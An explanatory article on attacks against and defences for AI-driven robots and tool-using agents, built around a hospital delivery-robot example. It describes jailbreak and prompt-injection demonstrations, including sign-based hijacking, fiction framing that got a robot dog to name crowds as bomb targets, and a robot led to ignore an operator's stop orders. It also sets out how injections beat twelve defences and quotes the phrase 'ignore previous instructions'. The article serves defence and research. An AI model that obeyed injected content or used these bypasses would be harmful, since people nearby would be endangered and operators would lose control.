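# Countermeasures against vulnerabilities in robots and tool-connected AI agents

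## How tool-connected robots work and where they can be attacked

In a tool-connected robot, an AI model steers the machine and can also call tools, which are outside software such as a database, a lift control or a messaging service. The model works as an agent. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it completes the task. If its actions move a physical body, such as a robot arm, a wheeled base or a humanoid, researchers call it an embodied agent.

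Robots of this kind are recent. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three generations of robots in *SoK*, a review of security and privacy in robotics. Early industrial robots repeated fixed trajectories in tightly controlled settings. Later machines calculated their own routes from mathematical models of their joints and environment, but could not interpret open-ended requests. The current generation adds foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad collections of text, images and other data. These networks turn ordinary language into a series of steps, or directly into movement.

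The same change gave attackers a new way to misdirect robots. With older robots, they generally had to tamper with the sensors, network or controller. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that altering information the model relies on can now be enough, because the model then generates the harmful movement itself.

### One delivery, step by step

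A hospital delivery robot might have wheels, a camera, a microphone and one arm. It might also be able to call the lift controls, the stock database and the staff messaging service. A nurse on the sixth floor could ask it to bring two bags of saline from the basement store.

The microphone picks up the request and speech software turns it into text. Vision software labels the corridor, lift door and two visitors that the camera records. Those labels go into the world state, the robot's stored description of its surroundings, its own position and the position of its arm. A model called the planner uses the request and the world state to produce a step-by-step plan: look up the shelf, call the lift, ride down, pick up two bags, come back, and message the nurse.

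"Look up the shelf" becomes a tool call, which is a structured message to the stock database, and the answer (shelf 4, 31 bags) is added to the planner's input. "Go to the lift" becomes a movement command. Navigation software works out a path, a controller converts the path into wheel speeds, and the motors turn. The camera then records that the lift has arrived with a patient's bed in it, so the world state changes and the planner adds a step to wait for the next lift.

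Liu and colleagues reduce this loop to a chain, which in words runs:

request, memory and sensor readings → world state → internal reasoning → plan → command → robot's new condition → new surroundings

Memory here includes the task history and any documents the robot has retrieved. A command may be a tool call or a movement. After each command, the sensors read the changed surroundings and the next round begins.

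For security, the arrows matter more than the items they connect. Several of them are trust boundaries, where information passes into a part of the system that has more power to act on it. For example, a line of text in the stock database has no effect while it is only stored, but it can cause an arm to move once it has influenced the plan.

Much of this machinery may sit outside the robot. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) models a ground robot that sends its sensor data to a nearby server. The server assembles a prompt, sends it to a language model in the cloud and converts the answer into commands. The paper describes two protected zones, the server and the robot, and six places where data cross their boundaries. In the hospital, these would be the nurse's interface, the link to the cloud model, any corridor cameras, the tools, the wireless link to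 the robot, and the corridor, which the robot senses and changes.

Some cloud models call tools while they compose an answer, so text from an outside service can influence the plan without first passing through the hospital's server. Nagaraja and colleagues also found that the design had no independent check on the meaning of a command between the user's request and the motors. They analysed an architecture on paper and attacked no robot, so they could show where harm could travel but not how often it would.

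### Planners and vision-language-action models

The planner in the hospital example picks from a fixed list of skills, which are ready-made routines such as "go to" or "grasp", and fills in the details rather than controlling the wheels directly. Boston Dynamics connected its four-legged robot Spot to Google's Gemini Robotics model in this way. The company's *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes limiting the model to moving between locations, capturing images, identifying objects, grasping them and placing them elsewhere. A lightweight script translates each choice into a command for the robot's software.

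A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a spoken or written request and outputs movements directly, sometimes several at a time. It replaces both the planner and the component that would otherwise turn a plan into executable actions.

A defender of a planner-based robot can read the plan before the robot moves, compare each tool call with a list of permitted ones, and check details such as the floor, shelf and speed. But Liu and colleagues warn that a model may produce a harmless-looking explanation when the coordinates, speed or grasp target have already changed, and someone who reads only the explanation will miss the change. A plan based on a false world state can also look sensible throughout.

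A VLA's defender can see the images and request that go in and the movement values that come out, but there may be no plan or explicit world state in between. Whether "Extend the arm eight centimetres" is safe depends on what is eight centimetres away, which the number alone does not show. Someone with access to the model's internals can look for warning signs there, but closed models rarely allow this, and Liu and colleagues consider the link between odd internal activity and physical danger unproved. The movement command is therefore the only place where a defender can dependably intervene.

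A hospital robot could easily combine both designs, using a planner for the route and tools and a VLA for the arm. "Pick up two bags" would then be a single line in the plan, and someone reading the plan would not see how the arm carries out that step.

### Where each attack enters

More capable robots offer more places to attack. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rank machines by capability in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of over 500 papers. A face-recognition door ranks lowest, and an attacker can reach it only through what it senses. A robot with memory and tools has the same weakness, plus the risk of unsafe tool calls and of corrupted memories that repeatedly cause the same bad behaviour.

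Liu and colleagues sort attacks by the first trust boundary the attacker compromises, and record the technique, the path through the system and the final effect separately. Other researchers often sort attacks by technique or by the resulting harm. Sorting by the first boundary is useful because very different attacks can end in the same collision.

| Attack | Trust boundary it crosses first | In the delivery robot |
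|---|---|---|
| **Jailbreak:** a request worded to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse | The channel for the user's own requests | Someone with a staff login words a request so that the planner agrees to block a fire exit |
| **Prompt injection:** content from a third party that a model wrongly treats as an instruction | The point where outside text, speech or images join the model's input | A note in a stock record, or a visitor's remark, redirects the delivery |
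| **Sensor attack:** interference that distorts a raw signal | The step from the physical world to the camera, microphone or other sensor | A pattern on a trolley makes the vision software miss the trolley |
| **Backdoor:** a harmful behaviour that someone plants in a model beforehand and a chosen trigger sets off | The supply of training data, models and add-ons, before the robot arrives | The arm works normally for months, then misplaces a load when a certain object is in view |
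| **Software intrusion:** a break-in to ordinary programs, networks or accounts | The robot's operating software, its radio links or its login credentials | An intruder on the hospital network alters commands on their way to the wheels |

The boundary can be hard to draw. For example, the microphone picks up the nurse's request and the visitor's remark as the same kind of signal. Only the nurse's request has authority over the robot, but nothing in the sound itself indicates this.

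Printed text raises a similar difficulty. *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (UC Santa Cruz, 2026) reports that words on signs and posters can hijack a robot's decisions. The camera may work perfectly, but the robot treats a correctly read sentence as a command, so a sharper camera would not help. A pattern that makes the vision software miss a trolley, however, corrupts the observation itself, so defending against it requires more robust perception.

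Attackers plant backdoors through the training data or a downloaded model. Because the trigger may be a word or an object in view, a backdoor is easy to misclassify as an attack on the robot's inputs. Attackers try to leave ordinary performance intact, so a robot that passes every routine delivery test may still have a backdoor.

Some attacks contain no instructions. Suppose a nurse requests saline, and a false stock record places it in a locked isolation room. The planner follows the request but sends the robot to the wrong place. Liu and colleagues separate the integrity of facts from the integrity of instructions because a filter that searches for suspicious commands would not detect the false record. Whoever entered the record might have broken into the database or had ordinary permission to edit it, so the robot's behaviour alone does not reveal the entry point. Identifying the entry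 point also does not explain why the system was open to attack.

Attackers also combine methods. *Skynet Starter Kit*, by Qu, Xu and Xiao, reports a security assessment of robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree in which prompt injection of the robot's AI agent led to full control of its software. Intruders can also bypass the model, as in the Bluetooth takeovers of Unitree robots that IEEE RAS covers in *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

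Researchers have studied these entry points unevenly. Liu and colleagues gathered 58 records of attacks up to mid-August 2026. Half involve sensors, and half involve the interface where a model's output becomes an executable command (one record can count under both). Six involve networks and supporting software, and only two involve memory, retrieved documents or the answers that tools return. These counts measure research attention, as Liu and colleagues caution, so a hospital should not use them to estimate how likely each attack is.

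### Two demonstrations on commercial robots

In 2024 Alex Robey, George Pappas and colleagues built RoboPAIR, a program that automatically searches for jailbreaks against robots controlled by language models. They tested it on three systems with different levels of access. They had all the code for Dolphins, a driving model, and part of the code for Clearpath's Jackal, a wheeled robot. With the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, they could only send prompts and read the replies. RoboPAIR jailbroke all three, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*.

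The Go2 result matters most because the attacker had no inside knowledge. The models tested are now old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. RoboPAIR showed that a technique from chatbot research also works on commercially available robots.

RoboPAIR used the channel meant for the robot's user. At the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, the research team BT6 attacked a Go2 using only what its standard camera and microphone picked up from its surroundings. The robot behaved aggressively, although the team had not broken into the controller, stolen credentials or changed the firmware, according to a news report by Antipov (2026), *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*. The tests used a newer model, Gemini Robotics-ER, in versions 1.6 and 2.0.

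The system was vulnerable because it treated its surroundings as a source of commands as well as facts. According to BT6, outside content could set the robot moving against its task or safety requirements, in effect replace the operator as the source of commands, and lead the robot to ignore, delay or reinterpret the operator's later orders. That last failure would be especially bad on a hospital ward, where a nurse's spoken "stop" might pass through the same compromised model. Antipov gives no count of attempts, so the demonstration shows that the failure can happen on a commercial robot but not how often.

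### Why a chatbot's safeguards do not carry over

Chatbot developers rely heavily on training models to refuse harmful requests and on filters for harmful text. Both depend on wording, so they can miss an instruction that sounds harmless but leads a robot to do something harmful. For example, "Put the tray down" is safe when the robot is beside a table, but following it could injure a patient if the robot is holding the tray above them.

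The same gap helps attackers who disguise their purpose. In Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, a researcher recounts that robots readily rejected openly violent commands, but their safeguards failed when the team presented a request as fiction. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds as the best places for an explosive device. Delivery robots must constantly detect where people are standing to avoid them, so developers can't simply train them to refuse that task.

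According to Liu and colleagues, BadRobot, an earlier study of jailbreaks against embodied agents, found that a model's verbal refusals do not reliably match the safety of its actions. Counting every missing refusal as a successful physical attack also overstates the danger. A jailbreak does physical damage only if the model accepts the request, the planner produces a plan that serves it, and the robot can carry out the plan. Many attacks that succeed as text fail at the last stage because the arm cannot reach, a collision limit intervenes, or the robot lacks the skill.

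A reader may have time to discard a chatbot's bad answer, but a robot's mistake, such as knocking over a drip stand, does damage as it happens. Small errors can also build on each other, because a slightly wrong turn changes what the camera records next and where the next movement starts.

Chatbots usually fall back on refusing a request, but refusing to act is a poor fallback for a mobile robot. Liu and colleagues review attacks that aim solely to make a robot freeze or stop repeatedly. If a delivery robot carrying an urgent drug halts in a lift doorway, it delays the patient's treatment, even though it did nothing that a content filter would flag.

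Robots also leave less time for safety checks than chatbots do. A chatbot's operator can delay a reply for two seconds while a second model reviews it, but a robot moving at one metre per second travels two metres in that time. Liu and colleagues note that large language or vision-language models may be too slow to supervise high-frequency control. A planner-based robot allows some time for review, because a checker can examine the plan while the robot is stationary. A VLA issues new movements continuously, so any check has to finish before the next movement is due.

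## What it means to fix a cause rather than a symptom

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. The delivery robot has one if a note in a stock record can change where the robot goes. The cause is the design feature that allows this. The planner receives the note and the nurse's request as a single block of text, and nothing in the design determines which one may set the destination. A symptom is a sign that someone is exploiting the weakness, such as an odd phrase in a record or a robot heading for the wrong ward. A countermeasure is anything a defender adds or changes to make an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful. It may act on the cause or only on a symptom.

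A countermeasure addresses the cause if the attack still fails, and for the same reason as before, when an attacker who knows exactly how the countermeasure works changes the attack to get around it. The change can be any easy variation, such as rewording an instruction, moving a poster or choosing a different object. The reason for the failure matters because attacks also fail by luck, for example when the robot's arm happens to be too short.

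A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" treats only a symptom, because an attacker can ask for the same thing in other words. But if the robot has no permission to open the isolation room, the door stays shut however the attacker words the note.

### SQL injection and its cure

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose the hospital's stock website has a search box, and its program builds each query by pasting whatever the user types into a line of SQL. A user who types SQL can then make the database run a command that the programmer never wrote, which may expose or alter every record.

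One response is to block or clean suspicious strings in the user's text. In March 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned software makers against relying on this. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI release secure by design alert* reports their view that cleaning the text stops some attacks but is brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often easy to bypass.

The agencies recommend parameterised queries instead. The program sends the database a complete query with an empty slot, and sends the user's text separately to fill it. The database treats that text only as a value to look up, so whatever an attacker types, even knowing how this works, changes only what the database searches for.

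Even though SQL injection has a complete fix, the fix took a long time to spread. According to David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, SQL injection is nearly 30 years old and peaked around 2010, when few websites were protected. It became rare only after a decade of breaches led to safer default settings.

### Why prompt injection has no such cure

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published the article in December 2025. David C, a technical director there, argues in it that a language model has no equivalent of the empty slot. The model receives the developer's instructions and the outside content in one prompt, and predicts the next token (a short piece of text) from everything that came before. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, the request and the hidden text are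 both earlier tokens.

Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions, mark outside content as data, or try to detect injections. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. They can make attacks harder, but prompt injection may never be fully fixable the way SQL injection is. David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker can mislead the model and to use ordinary code to limit the consequences. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

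This argument is based on how current models work, and David C qualifies it with "may". It also applies only to the model. Software around the model can stop outside text from choosing the robot's actions, which is the aim of CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. A hospital therefore can't yet remove the cause from its planner, but it may be able to remove it from the larger system that contains the planner.

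### Five causes

The attacks on the delivery robot exploit five underlying weaknesses. They can overlap in a single attack, and each calls for a different repair.

| Cause | A fix for the symptom | A fix for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Content treated as command:** outside text can direct the robot | Reject stock records that contain suspicious phrases | Set the destination from the nurse's request alone, and let a stock record supply only a shelf number and a quantity |
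| **Authority beyond need:** the robot can do more than its task requires | Alert staff when the robot opens an unusual door | Give the robot access only to the doors on this delivery's route, and end that access when the delivery ends |
| **Judgement in language that misses physical consequences:** a harmless sentence passes as a harmless movement | Add "put the tray down on a patient" to a list of forbidden requests | Measure what is under the tray, and block its release unless there is a clear, flat surface |
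| **Unverified beliefs about the world:** the robot acts on a stored fact without checking it | Flag stock entries that look unusual | Require a record from an identified member of the pharmacy staff, and compare it with a separate sensor on the shelf |
| **Unauthenticated parts:** devices, software or models join the system without proof of where they came from | Block the network address that an intruder used last time | Make the wheel controller reject any command without a valid digital signature from the robot's own computer |

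Content that doesn't look malicious can still cause trouble if a robot treats it as a command. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sign that reads "turn left". A perfect detector of malicious text would correctly let it through, and the robot might still abandon its route. The robot needs to determine whether a sign is authorized to change its task, but the detector only checks whether the text is harmful.

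Excess authority determines how much damage an attack can do. According to David C, the worst outcome of prompt injection in a tool-connected system is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. A planner that can only read the stock database is far less useful to an attacker than one that can also edit it and unlock the drug store.

The repairs in the right-hand column also have limits. Comparing a record with a shelf sensor does not help if the attacker controls both. Digital signatures depend on secret keys. Liu and colleagues cite research in which stolen keys and faulty configuration left robots running ROS 2, a common framework for robot software, exposed even with its security features on. One repair can also depend on another. The check under the tray uses the robot's record of where things are, so if someone has forged that record, the check can work as designed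 and still approve a dangerous release.

### Where language and physics come apart

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the third cause in the table in detail. It considers whether robots fail because of flaws in language models, older weaknesses in computer-controlled machines, or something else. It concludes that a significant class of failures comes from mismatches between the parts, and explains these failures through four insights.

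A robot can interpret a request correctly and still move unsafely. For example, a model can write a sensible plan for the clear instruction "Quickly grasp the fragile glass", but moving that quickly may require more acceleration than the gripper's friction can support, so the glass slips. Models learn words such as "push" and "lift" from text that doesn't record the force, the point of contact or the friction.

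The same action can also have different results, such as lowering a tray onto a table or onto a patient. In control theory, the robot's next state s′ depends on both its current state s and its action a, often written s′ = f(s, a). A fixed list of safe actions therefore can't be complete, and a check made before a movement starts may be out of date by the time the movement ends.

Small errors grow as they pass from perception to plan to movement. Ma and colleagues note that vision software usually passes on its best guess without an uncertainty estimate, so the planner gets no signal to slow the robot or look again.

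Finally, safe steps do not necessarily add up to a safe task. Ma and colleagues describe three layers that each solve their own problem, which in words runs:

goal = the best match to the request

path = the cheapest way to reach that goal, given the robot's estimated state

motor commands = the closest tracking of that path, given the same estimate

Each of the three layers can find its best answer, but none of them accounts for the risk to a patient unless a designer includes it. Information also gets lost between layers. If a nurse says to approach slowly because the patient has just had surgery, the motor controller receives a path and a speed, but not the reason. If a visitor then blocks the way, the controller has no information that making up lost time would be dangerous.

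This limits what a fix at the last layer can achieve. A safety filter, which changes or blocks movements that would leave a defined set of safe states, can keep the robot from touching anyone, but the robot can still carry the wrong drug to the wrong bed. Ma and colleagues argue that controlling movement can't repair a goal that was already wrong.

Their evidence comes from a synthesis of other researchers' benchmarks and experiments. It is good evidence that these mismatches exist, but it doesn't show what share of real failures they explain. Many of the examples are accidents, though an attacker could cause the same situations on purpose.

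### Where researchers have put their effort

Liu and colleagues collected 61 records of defences up to mid-August 2026, in addition to their 58 records of attacks. One record can count in several rows.

| Part of the system | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| User's requests | 15 | 8 |
| Cameras, microphones and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| World state | 4 | 8 |
| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
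| Action interface, where output becomes an executable command | 29 | 46 |
| Direct control of movement and stopping | 5 | 18 |
| Middleware, networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |

Defences are concentrated near the motors. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a sensible engineering preference for placing a barrier just before the model's commands become physical actions if nobody can fully trust the model. Such a barrier can work against many kinds of attack. But it may classify each movement correctly without detecting that someone has corrupted the robot's memory, and relying on it alone can lead to frequent false stops.

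Middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's parts, has only two defence records. One describes a check on the structure of commands, and the other describes a neural network that detects when someone is intercepting a military robot's traffic. Neither provides a way to prove who sent a command, which is needed to fix the cause in the last row of the table of causes.

Liu and colleagues deliberately left out most conventional robot security, so established ways of authenticating devices and messages hardly appear in the count. The count therefore doesn't show that networks are a hospital's greatest danger, or that nobody can protect them. The 46 defences at the action interface include programs that detect when a robot has failed at a task and methods for training robots from human corrections, both of which would be useful on a ward with no attackers. Researchers also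 publish more on what is easy to measure, such as the movements of a VLA in a simulator.

In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 on the security of language-model agents in general. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 3.9 to 1, and only 4.7% concerned the action layer, which covers misuse of tools and unsafe code. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found slightly more defences than attacks and placed half of the attacks at the action interface. The two teams chose different papers, and Hossain and colleagues recorded each paper's primary vulnerability while Liu and colleagues counted every part a paper covered.

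To estimate risk, a hospital would need to know how often attackers try each route against robots like its own, how often they succeed, and how much harm results.

### The trouble with "root cause"

Safety engineers have good reasons to distrust the search for a single cause. Leveson pointed out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that an investigator working backwards from an accident can always go back one more step. Where the chain of causes ends depends on the investigator's stopping rule, and an investigator who wants someone to blame tends to stop at a person.

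Leveson's example is the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The pilot meant to select a radio beacon called Rozo and typed "R", but the navigation computer matched this to a beacon near Bogotá instead, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. An investigator could blame the pilot for not checking the new course, the airline's training, the computer's display, the chart that labelled Rozo "R", or the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation data. Each fully explains how the typing led to the turn, and preventing another crash means dealing with all of them.

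When a note in a stock record sends a hospital's delivery robot into an isolation room, people could trace the failure to different causes. A model developer could point to the planner, which treated the note as an order, a security engineer to the robot's unnecessary access to the room, and a hospital manager to the rule that let anyone edit the record. Whether a repair fixes a cause depends on what the person making it counts as part of the system. Restricting the robot's access removes one of the conditions the attack needs, even though it leaves the planner unchanged.

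Removing one condition that allows an attack may also leave others in place. Leveson describes how cost cutting at the Bhopal chemical plant in India removed refrigeration, delayed maintenance and reduced the workforce before the 1984 disaster. A worker's omission while washing pipes triggered the leak, but the plant was in such a poor state that something else would eventually have triggered it. A robot with wide permissions, unchecked records and an open network is similarly exposed, so fixing the latest vulnerability may only change which one an attacker uses next.

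Repairing the cause is still valuable. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that eliminating a hazard usually works better and costs less than adding protection against it. Added protection can even create a hazard. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

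Some protection is worth having even if it doesn't remove the cause of a failure. Dulac and colleagues observe that a ship can be given lifeboats without predicting every way it might sink. Similarly, an emergency stop that cuts power to the robot's motors is useful whether the planner followed instructions on a poster, an intruder took control of the wheels or a sensor broke.

If the emergency stop button's wiring is separate from the planner, the button passes even the rewording test, because no sentence can turn the power back on. The test therefore needs a second question about whether the weakness remains after the countermeasure has worked. It does remain after an emergency stop, because if staff restart the robot without finding the note in the stock record, the planner can read the note again and send the robot to the same door.

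## Filtering inputs and training models to resist

If stock records and the nurse's request must share a prompt, a defender can still change the records before the planner reads them or train the planner to respond to them differently. Both approaches are popular because they require no changes to the rest of the robot. But both rely on a model to judge language correctly, so an attacker can keep looking for wording that the model misjudges.

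### Changing what the model reads

Spotlighting wraps outside text in markers and tells the model to distrust anything between them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the planner would read the nurse's order for saline again after the stock record. Paraphrasing has another model rewrite the record in neutral language before the planner reads it, which tends to remove any commanding tone.

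*Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) tested all three on injections that look like ordinary professional writing. In each trial, a model read a document, such as a fund report, where an attacker had planted a false conclusion using the document's own vocabulary. The table gives the attack success rate, here the share of trials in which the model followed the injection. Llama Guard 4 is a classifier that blocks text it labels unsafe.

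| Defence | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Spotlighting | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 8.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 11.1% | 24.4% | 20.0% |

Only paraphrasing helped on every model. Spotlighting halved the rate on Haiku but had no effect on Llama, whose answers never acknowledged the markers in the failed trials. A hospital therefore can't assume that a result from one planner will hold for another.

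The models are small, the documents are synthetic, and the attacker did not tailor the injections to the paraphraser. Pai leaves open whether someone could write an injection that survives neutral rewriting. A false stock record would probably survive, because it has no commanding tone to remove.

### Screening text with classifiers

A classifier used as an input filter checks each piece of text before it reaches the agent and blocks anything that resembles an attack. Developers usually build one by fine-tuning a small language model on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard were all built this way. Google's Model Armor does the same job, but its design is proprietary.

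Other filters test how a text affects a model. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably changed its behaviour. MELON runs an agent normally, then again with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as summarizing the tool results. A tool call that appears in both runs presumably came from the outside text, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

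Any filter has to trade missed attacks against false alarms. In Pai's trials with Haiku, Llama Guard 4 slightly reduced successful attacks but lowered the share of legitimate tasks completed from 94.4% to 77.8%. Hospitals are full of legitimate text that resembles commands, so a filter that removed every instruction from what the robot reads would also remove "Do not enter: infection control". Text that the robot reads through its camera needs separate filters.

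### Training a model to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace trained a model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's over anything in a tool's output. In the training examples, the correct answer followed a lower-ranked instruction if it was consistent with the higher-ranked ones. If they conflicted, the correct answer was the one the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction.

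StruQ and Meta SecAlign put instructions and data in separate sections of the prompt and train the model to ignore any instruction in the data section. Training only makes the model tend to respect this separation, and no software enforces it.

A ranking also needs correct labels, so other software would have to identify whether the nurse or a visitor spoke before the planner could rank what was said.

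### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack a model, add the successful attacks to its training data with the correct responses, and train it again. The simplest version uses a fixed collection of attacks. A stronger version searches for new attacks against the current model at every step. In mathematical terms it chooses the model's parameters θ to solve

minimize over θ: the average, over tasks, of [ the maximum over attacks a in A of harm(θ, task, a) ]

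where A is the set of attacks that the search can reach. The inner maximum matters because the model has to withstand the worst attack the search can find against it as it is now, instead of last year's attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that training image classifiers on fixed attacks quickly fails when attackers adapt, while searching for new attacks during training gives real robustness, though only against the kinds of attack included in the search. For language models, this search takes a lot of computation. One well-known automated attack needs 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to optimize a phrase of only 20 tokens.

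### SafeVLA: training movement under a safety cap

A model that outputs movements needs training on what those movements do. Borong Zhang and colleagues at Peking University (2025) developed a method for this in *SafeVLA*. During training in simulated homes, the robot earns reward for completing its task and incurs a cost for unsafe events such as hitting fragile objects. Training then solves

maximize J(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ b

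where J(θ) is the expected total reward for a task, C(θ) is the expected total safety cost, and b is the cap.

A simpler method would subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but the developer would then have to guess how many broken vases a completed errand is worth. The constrained version adjusts the penalty automatically. It solves

minimize over λ ≥ 0, maximize over θ: J(θ) − λ(C(θ) − b)

Training raises λ when cost exceeds the cap, so that unsafe events weigh more heavily, and lowers it when cost falls below the cap, so that the reward counts for more again.

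SafeVLA reduced cumulative safety cost by 83.58% and increased task success rate by 3.85% compared with the best earlier method. This is encouraging because safety training often makes robots overly cautious. The safer behaviour also carried over to surroundings different from those in training.

However, the cap applies to the average cost, so with b = 1 a robot can meet it whether it causes a bump of cost 1 on every delivery or a single accident of cost 1,000 in a thousand deliveries. The cost also covers only the events that the developers thought to include. SafeVLA reduces the third weakness described earlier, judgement that misses physical consequences, but it gives the robot no way to tell whose instruction it is carrying out.

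### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Developers reported near-zero attack success for most published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They had generally tested the defences on static attacks, which are fixed texts from earlier collections, or on automated attacks that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations tested 12 of these defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or revised with knowledge of how the defence responds.

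Their search attack starts with a pool of candidate injections. A language model proposes variations, the program tries each on the defended system, and another model scores the result from 1 to 10. The best candidates go back into the pool, and the search repeats for up to 800 queries per scenario. In the learning attack, an attacking model makes five attempts per session and receives the response and a score after each. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights to favour what worked. The researchers also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

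| Defence | How it works | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized warning to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on injections, with separate sections | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains on injections, with separate sections | 96% |
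| Protect AI Detector | Classifier | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 94% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a secret key survives | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 89% |

The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against jailbreaks, and StruQ and Data Sentinel against injections into simple text tasks. The others were tested on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks with tools, where the figure is the share of scenarios in which the search found at least one working injection. The AgentDojo figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

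Static tests made both defenses look far more effective than the search did. With Meta SecAlign as the underlying model, static attacks succeeded in 1% of scenarios under spotlighting and 4% under sandwiching, while the search succeeded in 99% under either. The prompting contributed little to the low static rates, since static attacks succeeded in only 5% of scenarios without it. GPT-5 Mini resisted both kinds of attack better. No static attack worked on it, and the search succeeded in 47% of scenarios with spotlighting and 69% with sandwiching, against 75% with neither, so spotlighting may well have helped that model.

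The successful injections got past sandwiching by presenting the attacker's task as a step that the user's own task required, so repeating the user's request only reinforced them. Many got past classifiers because they read like routine office policy, and a filter that blocked them would have blocked real policies too. MELON depends on the injected text having the same effect in the original run and the comparison run. The search broke it in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker didn't know about the defence, and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked and could make the injection inactive in the comparison run.

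Some filters also made the system complete fewer legitimate tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of legitimate tasks completed (benign task success) fell from 74% without a filter to 39% with either Protect AI Detector or PIGuard. With PromptGuard it was 72%, but PromptGuard stopped almost no attacks.

People did even better than the programs. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded in each, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the contestants because it matches hundreds of people with one run of a program, but the best individual who tried all 29 still reached 75%.

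Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, so they gave the attacker generous conditions, including a classifier's confidence score after each attempt. Someone leaving notes for a hospital robot would get less feedback, but the search for a successful attack often took few attempts. Against spotlighting and sandwiching on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before a success was 14, and a patient visitor could leave that many notes.

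The researchers left out CaMeL and similar designs, which set the agent's plan before it reads any outside text. Against these designs, the injections would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios, whatever their wording.

### Where current models stand

Models have improved a great deal since those tests. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people write injections against leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., March 2026) analyses one of these competitions. Gray Swan worked with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers to turn competition entries into a benchmark of 37 scenarios. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks that worked on many models.

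Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports that an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success on this benchmark after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, the chance after 15 attempts was 9.2%, and for most others it was between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a graphical interface, with a 4.1% chance of a successful attack after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The graphical result is perhaps the most relevant to a robot that reads signs through a camera, since the model in that test works from what is on a screen.

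The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, so its scores become outdated. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. The September card lists 4.8% for the same model, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

Anthropic also reports tests with attackers that had practised on the test scenarios or on an earlier Claude model. The safeguards in the table are probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions. In the browser, a classifier also blocks dangerous tool calls.

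| Setting for Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
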